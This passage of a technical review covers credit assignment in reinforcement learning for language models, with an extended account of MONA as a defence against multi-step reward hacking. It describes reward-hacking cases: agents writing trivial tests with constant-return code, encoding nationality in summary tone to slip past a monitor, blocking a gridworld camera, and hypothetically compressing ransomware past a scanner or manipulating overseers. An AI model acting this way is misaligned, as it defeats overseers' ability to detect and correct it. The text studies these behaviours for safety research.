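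Setlur and colleagues also tried scoring each step by the prover's raw chance of success, Q_μ, instead of by the change in that chance. The policy learned to open its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often produced only a muddled solution after it. A capable prover can still solve a problem after it has been restated, so the line earned a high score without making progress, whereas scoring by the change would give it roughly zero. In an idealized update that compares every possible action from the same state, both scores would train the same policy, because subtracting V_μ(s) lowers every action's score by the same amount. Real training uses only a few samples, and there the choice of score determined whether the policy learned to solve problems.

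### Scores from finished answers

A reward model can produce step scores even if it has only ever seen labels for complete answers. Yuan and colleagues achieve this by defining the reward for an answer y through two language models, one that learns (φ) and a fixed reference model:

r(y) = β · log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

Training adjusts π_φ until r(y) separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and every token gets its own score:

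r(token t) = β · log( π_φ(token t) / π_ref(token t) )

These token scores turn out to be forecasts. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to token t equals

q(t) = β · log E[ exp( r(y)/β ) ]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. To see why, note that exp(r(y)/β) is just π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), a product of one ratio per token. In the average over the reference model's completions, the later π_ref factors cancel. What remains of the later tokens is the total probability that π_φ gives to all completions, which is 1. Only the ratios up to token t are left, and their logarithm times β is the running total.

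The value q(t) lies between the average reward of the possible completions and the highest one, which correspond roughly to the soft and hard labels. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to finish with an answer worth 0 or an answer worth 1. Then q(t) is 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues chose. With a small β, a partial answer therefore gets a score close to that of its best possible completion. These scores depend on the rewards the model has learned, which may be inaccurate. If the model overrates a certain kind of answer, the tokens that lead to it also get too much credit.

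PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025), uses these scores in reinforcement learning and keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest attempts. It adds the reward-to-go of the token scores to the outcome credit. PRIME needed 40% as many training steps as outcome-only training to reach the same reward. The reward model only spreads an outcome signal over the tokens, so its dense scores contain no independent judgement of the reasoning.

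*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly connects the reward for each step to the final answer. Its model predicts h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that every earlier step was right, and gives the step a reward of log(1 − h(t)). If two steps have error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the two rewards add up to log 0.72. A step counts as wrong when the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, so the grader has to judge what could follow the step as well as the step itself.

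### Local and far-sighted rubrics

A rubric can require either kind of judgement. A judge can decide whether "the query is well formed" from the query alone, but deciding whether "this brings the report closer to completion" requires an idea of the finished report and of what is still missing.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, use a rubric of the far-sighted kind to train a research agent that searches the web, visits pages and writes a report. Each task has a list of requirements for the final report, and a judge model compares every page the agent visits with each requirement. The judge also sees which supporting facts earlier pages have already supplied. It assigns one of three levels:

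- Level 0, worth nothing, is for pages that fail to load, are irrelevant or only repeat known facts.
- Level 1, worth 0.2, is for a new fact that helps indirectly or covers a secondary part of the requirement.
- Level 2, worth 0.5, calls for "new, direct, specific, well-supported evidence that substantially satisfies a core factual requirement", or for a key premise if the requirement concerns reasoning.

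The visit's score is the sum over all requirements, capped at 1. When Zhu and colleagues removed the record of earlier facts, so that the agent could earn credit for the same information twice, scores fell by an average of 3.0 points on three benchmarks.

The score's foresight comes mostly from the requirements, which someone wrote before the run to describe a good report. The judge doesn't see the final report or predict whether the agent will use the page, so a useful page earns credit even if the agent later writes a bad report. The score therefore depends less on outcomes than a predicted chance of success would, but it still rewards the agent for gathering material that helps only at the end.

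*Dr.Credit* also contains a local criterion with a long credit horizon. A small part of the outcome reward depends on formatting, including whether the search calls contain a query, so formatting affects the credit of every turn. By contrast, the far-sighted score for a page visit goes to that visit and to the search that found the page.

The formula for the advantage adds each turn's process score only to that turn, but this credit for searches makes the horizon longer. A search at turn 2 receives the scores of any pages from its results that the agent opens later, plus 0.1 for each requirement that the text of an unopened result supports. Opening a useful result at turn 6 therefore changes the update to turn 2.

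Passing credit back in this selective way worked better than passing it to all earlier turns. The average over four benchmarks rose from 59.7 with scores for visits alone to 60.4 with credit for finding the pages, and to 61.7 with credit for unopened results. Sending all process credit backwards with a discount factor of 0.95 reduced the average to 59.9. Removing the outcome term from the research turns lowered performance by 2.3 points on three benchmarks.

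*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) scores every action in hindsight. After a run ends, it adds the final observation to the context of each earlier step and computes how many times as likely the policy is to take the same action with that observation as without it. It then compares each ratio with the run's average and uses the result to scale the step's share of the final reward. The method makes no forecast, and credit still depends fully on the actual outcome, so every scaled return is zero when the final reward is zero.

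### Checks that a program can run

Programs can score intermediate turns without a judge or a forecast. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, train agents on tasks such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the other alarms. Each task has acceptance checks that decide success at the end. *ProCredit* runs them again after every turn and rewards the change in the share that pass:

r(t) = c · ( Φ(t) − Φ(t−1) )

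Suppose there are three checks and c = 0.5. An agent reads the list of alarms, moves the wake-up alarm and switches off one of the two others. It earns 0, 0.17 and 0.17 for these steps, in that order. Reading the list earns nothing because it doesn't change any alarms, although the agent could hardly do the task without it.

Under step-only credit, these scores would never reinforce reading the list. Ma and colleagues use an undiscounted reward-to-go, which gives that turn credit for both later changes, 0.33 in total. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of tasks, compared with 66.3% under GRPO. Adding the final progress to the score of the whole run, without crediting turns separately, gave 65.4%. More generally, if later rewards cannot reach a preparatory step, the grader has to score that step highly before its benefit appears, and a grader that learns to do so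 from outcomes can also learn to give high scores to the wrong kind of preparation.

Another advantage of the acceptance checks over the tests-then-code task is that the agent doesn't write them, so it cannot raise its score by making them trivial.

Narrower checks look only at the form of an action. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into stages and rewards the agent when a stage meets its stated goals. Code verifies some of these goals, and a language model judges the rest. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, for example, the agent could fool the model by running the same test command several times. The researchers therefore added programs that detect repeated commands and commands that do nothing. These checks can only subtract from the reward, so the agent cannot increase its reward by making many harmless tool calls.

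### How accurate the graders are

ProcessBench contains 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The score combines a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. Rahman and colleagues' best model scored 67.5, compared with 61.9 for the general-purpose model GPT-4o and 56.5 for a smaller PRM trained on PRM800K. A grader that scores 67.5 and does equally well on both kinds of solution misjudges about one in three.

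*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which provides human labels for the steps of tool-using agents, reports that tool use is harder to grade than mathematics. It has a neutral label for exploration that neither helps nor harms. Language models struggled to tell such steps from errors, much like the general-purpose PRMs that Qiu and colleagues tried. Under step-only credit, a judge with this weakness would teach the agent to explore less. A high share of correct steps can also mislead. In the benchmark, weaker agents sometimes had a higher share than stronger ones because they gave up early, before errors could accumulate.

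*ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives a grader the history of a task and two possible next actions, one correct and one incorrect, and tests whether it can tell them apart. Like ProcessBench, it measures whether a grader recognizes a correct step. Neither benchmark measures how well a grader predicts success, which is the purpose of scores from sampled continuations and finished answers. An agent can recover from a wrong step, so a grader that predicts success accurately may rate that step quite highly and do badly on these benchmarks.

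### How training magnifies the errors

A grader's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a poor predictor of its accuracy in training, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Suppose a grader overrates a kind of empty step that the policy writes one time in a thousand. This error barely affects the grader's benchmark accuracy. In training, however, each such step gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, until the error affects most of what the policy writes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on PRM scores, which rose above 0.9 while true accuracy stayed below 4%.

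How the algorithm combines the scores can make this worse. Reward-to-go adds up the errors of all later steps along with their scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this lets a policy exploit steps with undeservedly high rewards. PURE responded to this problem by using the minimum instead of the sum. Step-only credit avoids the accumulation, but it leaves no later evidence to offset each error.

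Changing how the grader learns can delay the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a PRM that learned from step labels with one that learned without them. Policies eventually exploited both, but took substantially longer to exploit the unsupervised one. The policy trained on the unsupervised PRM eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. Another form of exploitation was giving empty or nonsensical answers that the PRM scored highly. These trivial answers disappeared after a change to the reward model, but the policy still exploited the scores by writing its whole solution as one long step, so the grader could find fault with only one step.

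Cui and colleagues found that a reward model kept fixed during training started out accurate but steadily became less so as the policy's answers grew less like the ones the reward model had learned from. Reward models that kept learning from the policy's new attempts became more accurate. This is a strong argument for updating the grader, but the new labels in PRIME are outcomes, so each update also brings the latest outcomes into the step scores. In the tests-then-code task, a grader that keeps learning from pass rates would be trained on more and more trivial tests followed by perfect results, and would become more confident in scoring those tests 1.0. Fresh labels for test quality would avoid this, but someone would have to produce them throughout training, and Cui and colleagues used outcome labels because step labels were too expensive to collect at that pace.

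## Short credit as a safeguard against multi-step reward hacking

MONA combines step-only credit with an overseer who scores each step without observing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return by following an undesired plan with at least two steps that are each necessary for that return but insufficient alone. For example, writing trivial tests gains the agent nothing until it also writes code that passes them. MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly.

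### From approval to training

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action that an overseer would rate most highly instead of the one that best achieves a goal. A related training proposal became known as process-based supervision. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) describes the version Byrnes learned from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who credits Christiano with most of the idea. An AI thinks inside a sealed computer environment and then proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending an email. Auditors review a small share of these proposals and judge how good each step looks before anyone carries it out. The training update based on their judgement applies only to what the AI did since its previous proposal.

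Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem. If an AI gains a little money or influence without anyone noticing, and does better at its task as a result, ordinary training reinforces the behaviour. Over time the AI seeks power more boldly and hides it better. An update that doesn't depend on real-world consequences cannot reinforce an action for the benefits of such a gain.

The term "process supervision" has since changed its meaning. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told Filan (2025) in an interview that it now typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing the sum of the rewards. An agent trained on the sum learns steps that look good and lead to a high final reward, and a hack can satisfy both conditions.

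### The objective and its incentives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected reward-to-go. At step i, MONA looks instead for the action that maximizes

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

The first term is the immediate reward from the environment. The second is the approval, the overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness. The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human ratings or a language model, and producing it may even take a research project. It must not use the action's observed consequences, which rules out labels from sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's.

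Farquhar and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that MONA's objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states, rewards or approvals. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it produces, and from each state to its rewards and to the next state. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that quantity to a reward that the objective counts. In the revenue task, ordinary training counts the reward at turn 10 when it credits turn 3, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward in between. Under MONA, the action at turn 3 still affects turn 10, but the objective for turn 3 counts nothing that happens later.

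The agent has an incentive to control the approval it is about to get, for example by misleading the overseer about what the action will achieve. The theorem assumes that later events do not affect the approval, so it does not cover an overseer who waits to see the result.

MONA can discourage a hack that the overseer does not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money through a computer and discovers it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers train against the scanner in the ordinary way, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because compression leads to profit later. MONA would reinforce the compression only if it looked useful to the overseer, who need not have thought of this trick in advance.

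### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment ran the tests-then-code task on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received short Python problems, wrote ten tests for each and then wrote a solution. A second, fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the solution was the share of the tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code.

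The model was too good at such problems for training to improve it, so the researchers told it in its prompt that it was a bad programmer. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One problem was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested it on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences and single letters.

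After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on functions that return a constant. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list on the sorting problem. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward on its own tests, but the MONA agent did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

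The weights help explain why ordinary training went so badly wrong. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so a modest gain in the pass rate could outweigh a large loss in test quality. Under MONA, the weight affects the size of the update to the tests but not which tests training reinforces.

Filan questioned this result because a trivial test can be correct, so a judge of correctness should score it as highly as a thorough one, and MONA would then not favour either. Lindner replied that the judge probably favoured more comprehensive tests, although its prompt did not ask for them, and that this was probably the main reason MONA avoided trivial ones. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner expected MONA to avoid the hack there too, because the model does not start out writing trivial tests and nothing would push it towards them. Filan was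 less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

Both agents had the same judge, so the judge's preferences cannot explain the difference between them. But those preferences matter for predicting results in other settings. Short credit removed the pressure to write trivial tests, and the agent wrote good ones because of the judge and its own initial habits.

### Summaries that carry a secret

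In the second experiment, the same model summarized each loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, while income minus expenses predicted it in 70% of cases. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

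MONA reached roughly this limit. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change. The ordinary agent was passing on the nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English.

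The monitor had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties teach agents to hide their reasoning, but better evidence that long credit teaches an agent to send useful information forward in whatever way comes easily to it.

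The MONA agent made good decisions even though it was not rewarded for writing informative summaries. Lindner attributes this to the applications containing only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries having no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He would expect some loss of performance with long files and short summaries, unless the approval also rewarded the agent for including the relevant facts.

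### When approval comes from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the summary's score. Credit still stopped at the summary, and the agent had no reason to coordinate with its next step. But the agent could still influence the frozen model. It soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

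This score comes from one sampled continuation, and Math-Shepherd builds its labels from such continuations. Combining step-only credit with labels of that kind is unlikely to give the protection that MONA gave with a separate judge.

The researchers also used a frozen decision-maker to study how the hack develops under ordinary training. They gave it the ordinary agent's summaries and compared its rewards with the agent's. Early in training, the agent earned only slightly more, so the summaries were influencing a model that had learned nothing about them. Towards the end, the frozen model earned only about half as much as the agent, which had learned to decode its own hints. The hack started as a way to influence any reader and later became coordination between the agent's two steps.

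Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What limits or weakens it |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task and asks whether the step would help | Rejects useful steps that the overseer could not build on |
| Judges the step's usefulness if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does | The agent may make the step look better than it is |
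| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

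They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in the main language-model experiments.

In the interview, Filan said that MONA fails when the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but misses the hack behind it. For instance, an overseer might see that a new corporate structure will be profitable but not that the profits will come from something shady. An overseer who can't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the step, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will disapprove. Lindner thought that people would seldom foresee only the reward, but agreed that a prediction market could have this problem. A PRM that learns only to predict success has it by design.

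### Blocking the camera

Both language-model tasks have only two steps. To study longer plans, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in which an agent pushes boxes around a four-by-four board. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, each move subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

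To calculate approval, the researchers trained a separate policy to push in just one box and computed its expected reward from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't bring this policy closer to its goal, so the move gets no extra approval. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from one, which is MONA, to all 50. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, hacking appeared first from starting positions where it led to reward quickly, and eventually became the dominant behavior. When the researchers changed the board so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began hacking only at longer horizons.

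Random errors in the approval did less harm than Lindner had expected. They made the agent less competent at short horizons, so it had to look further ahead to solve the task, but the horizon at which hacking began hardly changed. This left a range of horizons that were both safe and effective, which he estimated at roughly 5 to 15 steps. A systematic bias in favour of the first move of a hack would be more dangerous than random errors, and Lindner considers it an open question how often overseers have such a bias.

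The researchers also tested whether MONA avoids hacks only because the agent never tries them. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The changed incentive was therefore enough to remove a hack the agent already knew.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated exact rates from the data that the original team had released:

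| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer, Heath's pilot | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows repeat the original result without a new run. For the third, Heath replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the outputs of two small classifiers. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to an episode of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack.

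The absence of hacking in the third row means little, because the agent mostly failed to do anything useful and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings in the pilot had only one run. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or a hacking one. The set-up was also easier in one respect than the situation for which Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, where the overseer cannot recognize hacks. Such an overseer could not label the examples of hacking that a classifier needs in order to learn to predict it.

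### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not stop the agent from cheating within a step. In the coding experiment, an agent could write thorough tests and then a program that listed every test input with its expected output. This sometimes happened under both methods, though more often under ordinary training, and the penalty for long code discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to find and fix, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer and less chance to move into unfamiliar situations. This practical argument weakens as steps get longer. In the process-based supervision that Byrnes describes, five hours of hidden brainstorming followed by one proposed email count as a single step.

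Byrnes also expects the agent to learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Its explanations to the auditors could gradually become manipulation, and even disinformation on points they cannot check. But he accepts Karnofsky's view that this is a less dangerous habit than manipulating people to escape control.

A harder objection, which Filan takes from a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, is that an overseer's imagination can also be fooled. Suppose an AI is writing a book and its overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer pictures a bestseller but doesn't notice that it would be propaganda for AI, the paragraph gets approval because it begins a long-term hack. A policy that maximized approval perfectly could then plan such hacks from start to finish.

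Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but argued that training improves a policy through small changes, so it would move towards this one only if the early steps of the hack already looked better to the overseer than honest alternatives. Filan offered a hypothetical case in which they do. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves the overseer pleasantly woozy. The overseer foresees approving of it later and so approves now, and each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner did not object to the logic, but questioned how often the first step of a hack would attract approval in this way. The experiments provide little evidence on that question, because their hacks begin with moves that look pointless or odd, such as repeating one test ten times or parking a box in front of a camera.

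### Why there is no guarantee

A hack can also begin by accident. A step that earns approval for good reasons may happen to make a hack possible, and a later step can then exploit it for its own immediate reward. Filan suggested that in the loan experiment, a model might by chance summarize Welsh and English applications slightly differently, and MONA would then reward it for detecting the difference at the decision step. Lindner thought that stronger training might find such differences, although an accidental difference is less likely to convey a complicated message than a single fact about nationality.

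Nor can one prove in general that looking further ahead brings the agent more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with two paths and three rewards on each:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends up with −91. An agent that looks at all three steps takes the upper path again. The one-step agent chose the better path by luck, and an agent could also take the first step of a hack by luck. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because they expect long hacks to be hard to find by accident.

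If developers have given a model a stable character, that character may also lead it to pursue a hack that nothing in the reinforcement learning encouraged. Byrnes suspects that the approval itself could reinforce long-term desires. Auditors approve of steps they expect to turn out well, so an AI that cares about outcomes will often do well in an audit. Training would correct the AI when it gave up immediate approval for a later goal, but a capable AI might first do this when correction would come too late.

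### Good plans that overseers do not understand

An agent that learns only what its overseer approves of will miss some excellent plans. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it. They do prove that MONA can outperform its teacher. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward that an expert policy π would go on to earn after it. Immediate reward and approval then add up to Q_π(s, a), the expert's expected return if it takes action a and afterwards continues as usual. MONA picks the action with the highest Q_π in every state, and a standard theorem about policy improvement gives

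V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s)

A perfect imitator would earn exactly V_π(s). The result concerns the measured reward, and it requires approval that reflects the expert's prospects accurately.

How far the agent can surpass the expert is an empirical question. Lindner is optimistic because judging an idea is easier than inventing one. He often recognizes that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, added that Lee Sedol and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it. Some of the strange opening moves from Go programs also make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes.

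Byrnes expects this safeguard to severely limit AI that could otherwise transform the world, perhaps so much that it could do nothing significant. His main argument is that auditors lack the context to judge the AI's proposals. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the design cannot distinguish it from a thousand similar but useless ones. The AI has no incentive to prefer the useful question, because its reward depends only on how the proposal looks. Requests for information are especially difficult to judge. If the AI proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor cannot tell whether it really is unsure.

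One possible remedy, which Farquhar and colleagues allow, is for the agent to explain each action before the overseer scores it. The explanation supplies the missing context but also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer within that step. Byrnes bases his estimate on a kind of future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, and warns that the estimate may not apply to language models. MONA produced better programs in the coding experiment, but this does not settle the disagreement, because a judge could rate each test without any history of the project and the program got its own reward from running the tests.

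### Longer tasks

The language-model evidence comes from tasks with two steps, far fewer than the dozens of turns in a typical software-engineering run. The team began with more complex tasks, but Lindner recalls that the agents of the time did not try reasonable strategies often enough for any reinforcement learning to work. In June 2025 he expected that such experiments had become much easier, and said the follow-up he most wanted was experiments in realistic settings. Heath's extension still used the gridworld.

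The researchers also report an unsuccessful experiment with longer episodes. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways to collude, including one in which an agent willing to pay more than usual opened with a bid of 0.0001 and the other opened with 0.01. But they always returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no stable hack for short credit to prevent. The team attributed this to the difficulty of training several agents over long episodes.

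Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward, and MONA would probably lower measured performance. They thought it would be useful when an overseer can no longer tell whether a strategy is good or merely exploits the reward, or when even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable.

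## Whether outcome-only training generalizes better

Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to lower measured performance, at least for the systems of early 2025. A broader argument against step-level grades is that models trained only on outcomes generalize better. If so, developers who grade steps to shorten the credit horizon would get less capable models.

"Better" can mean four different things:

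- Accuracy: the model solves more new problems of the kind it trained on.
- Transfer: its skills carry over to tasks of another kind.
- Resistance to gaming: when the reward rises, the work has really improved.
- Sample efficiency: the model reaches a given level with fewer attempts or fewer labels.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Step scores have a good record on sample efficiency in mathematics, where the method of Setlur and colleagues and PRIME both learned faster than outcome-only training. Both derived their step scores from outcomes, which are cheap to label. Step labels from human annotators would add a large cost that sample counts don't include.

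### Early reasons for grading only the outcome

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome feedback with process feedback on grade-school mathematics problems. Outcome feedback led to similar error rates on final answers with fewer labels, but left more mistakes in the reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) describes the outcome-trained reasoning as often "flaky".

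In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping process reward models (PRMs). First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned grader invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for picking the best of several answers and for guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

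*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble with step rewards. The researchers split solutions into steps at sentence ends, line breaks or special tags, and scored the steps with a judge model, rules that matched intermediate values, or a measure of the model's uncertainty. No design gave a useful signal on any of three model sizes or either of two datasets. Even plausible step rewards suited only one kind of task, and a reward that worked in principle for linear algebra was quite different from one suited to logical inference.

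These objections concern cost, feasibility and gaming, and none of them is evidence about transfer. The case for better transfer is that a step grader rewards the methods its designers had in mind, while an outcome reward accepts any method that works. A model trained on outcomes can therefore find more general methods, but it can just as easily find shortcuts. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these shortcuts are what hurts generalization. An outcome reward also gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to a sound solution with a mistake in the last line.

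One study sorted solutions to mathematics and coding problems into four groups, according to whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was right. Much like the outcome reward, the scores from two process reward models (PRMs) followed the correctness of the answer more closely than the validity of the reasoning, and both PRMs rated lucky guesses about as highly as good solutions. Switching from outcome rewards to a PRM may therefore do little to discourage shortcuts.

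There is a strong case that outcome rewards resist gaming better when a program can check the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as difficult to hack if the verifier is trustworthy, whereas learned step graders can be biased and open to gaming. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that PRMs are more prone to reward long solutions full of empty steps. But this advantage comes from checking with a program and has little to do with whether the check runs after each step or only at the end. A program that checks single steps can also be hard to game, and a judge model can be easy to game even if it grades only final reports.

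### From planning trips to answering questions

The most direct evidence on transfer in tool-using agents comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained agents on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which the agent uses six tools to look up flights, hotels and other details, then writes an itinerary. Automatic checks test the itinerary against commonsense rules, such as not inventing facts, and hard constraints, such as the user's budget. The agents first learned from 1,198 successful example runs, which averaged 9.2 tool calls each, and then trained with GRPO on about 1,000 further requests.

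An itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check. Wu and colleagues compared four rewards:

- The success-only reward is 1 for a successful itinerary and 0 otherwise.
- The semi-sparse reward also adds 1 for each of the two groups of checks that the itinerary passes completely.
- The densest reward adds the share of checks passed in each group as well.
- The staged reward starts as the densest one and changes to success-only during training.

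An itinerary that passes all the commonsense checks and half of the hard constraints earns 0 under the success-only reward, 1 under the semi-sparse reward and 2.5 under the densest one.

The table gives the success rate on 1,000 TravelPlanner test requests ("trips") and the average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks ("questions"), in percent. The agents had not trained on the questions, and their only tool for answering them was a Wikipedia search engine.

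| Reward | 1.5B trips | 1.5B questions | 3B trips | 3B questions | 7B trips | 7B questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (before reinforcement learning) | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Success-only | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Densest | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 16.9 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

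Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with the densest reward was the best at planning trips but the worst at answering questions. It scored 0.1 to 4.0 points lower than the model trained with the success-only reward on all seven question-answering benchmarks. Wu and colleagues conclude that overly dense rewards make a model overfit to TravelPlanner.

Density cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the success-only reward also lowered the 7B model's score, from 41.9% to 38.7%. Only the semi-sparse reward raised it. The ranking of the rewards also changes with model size. The densest reward transferred better than success-only at 1.5B, and the two tied at 3B. The staged reward transferred worst of the four at 1.5B and best at 3B. At every size, however, the semi-sparse reward transferred better than both success-only (by 2.6 to 4.2 points) and the densest reward (by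 1.3 to 6.2 points), which is evidence for a moderate amount of detail in the final score.

The amount of training can matter as much as the reward. Training the 3B model on 2,000 requests instead of 1,000, with the same staged reward, raised its success on trips slightly, from 49.9% to 50.8%, but lowered its average on questions from 35.0% to 32.2%. This drop is larger than the gap between the densest and success-only rewards at 7B. A single benchmark, Bamboogle, accounts for 44% of the 7B model's total loss under the densest reward. A difference of two points is therefore weak evidence about which reward generalizes better.

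The more important fact for short credit is that all four rewards are outcome rewards, computed from the finished itinerary. Under GRPO, a flight search at the second turn therefore gets its credit from the final itinerary in every condition. Wu and colleagues varied how much detail the final score contains, but the credit horizon always extended to the end. They mention step-level bonuses only as something that might help on long tasks.

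### Harder problems of the same kind

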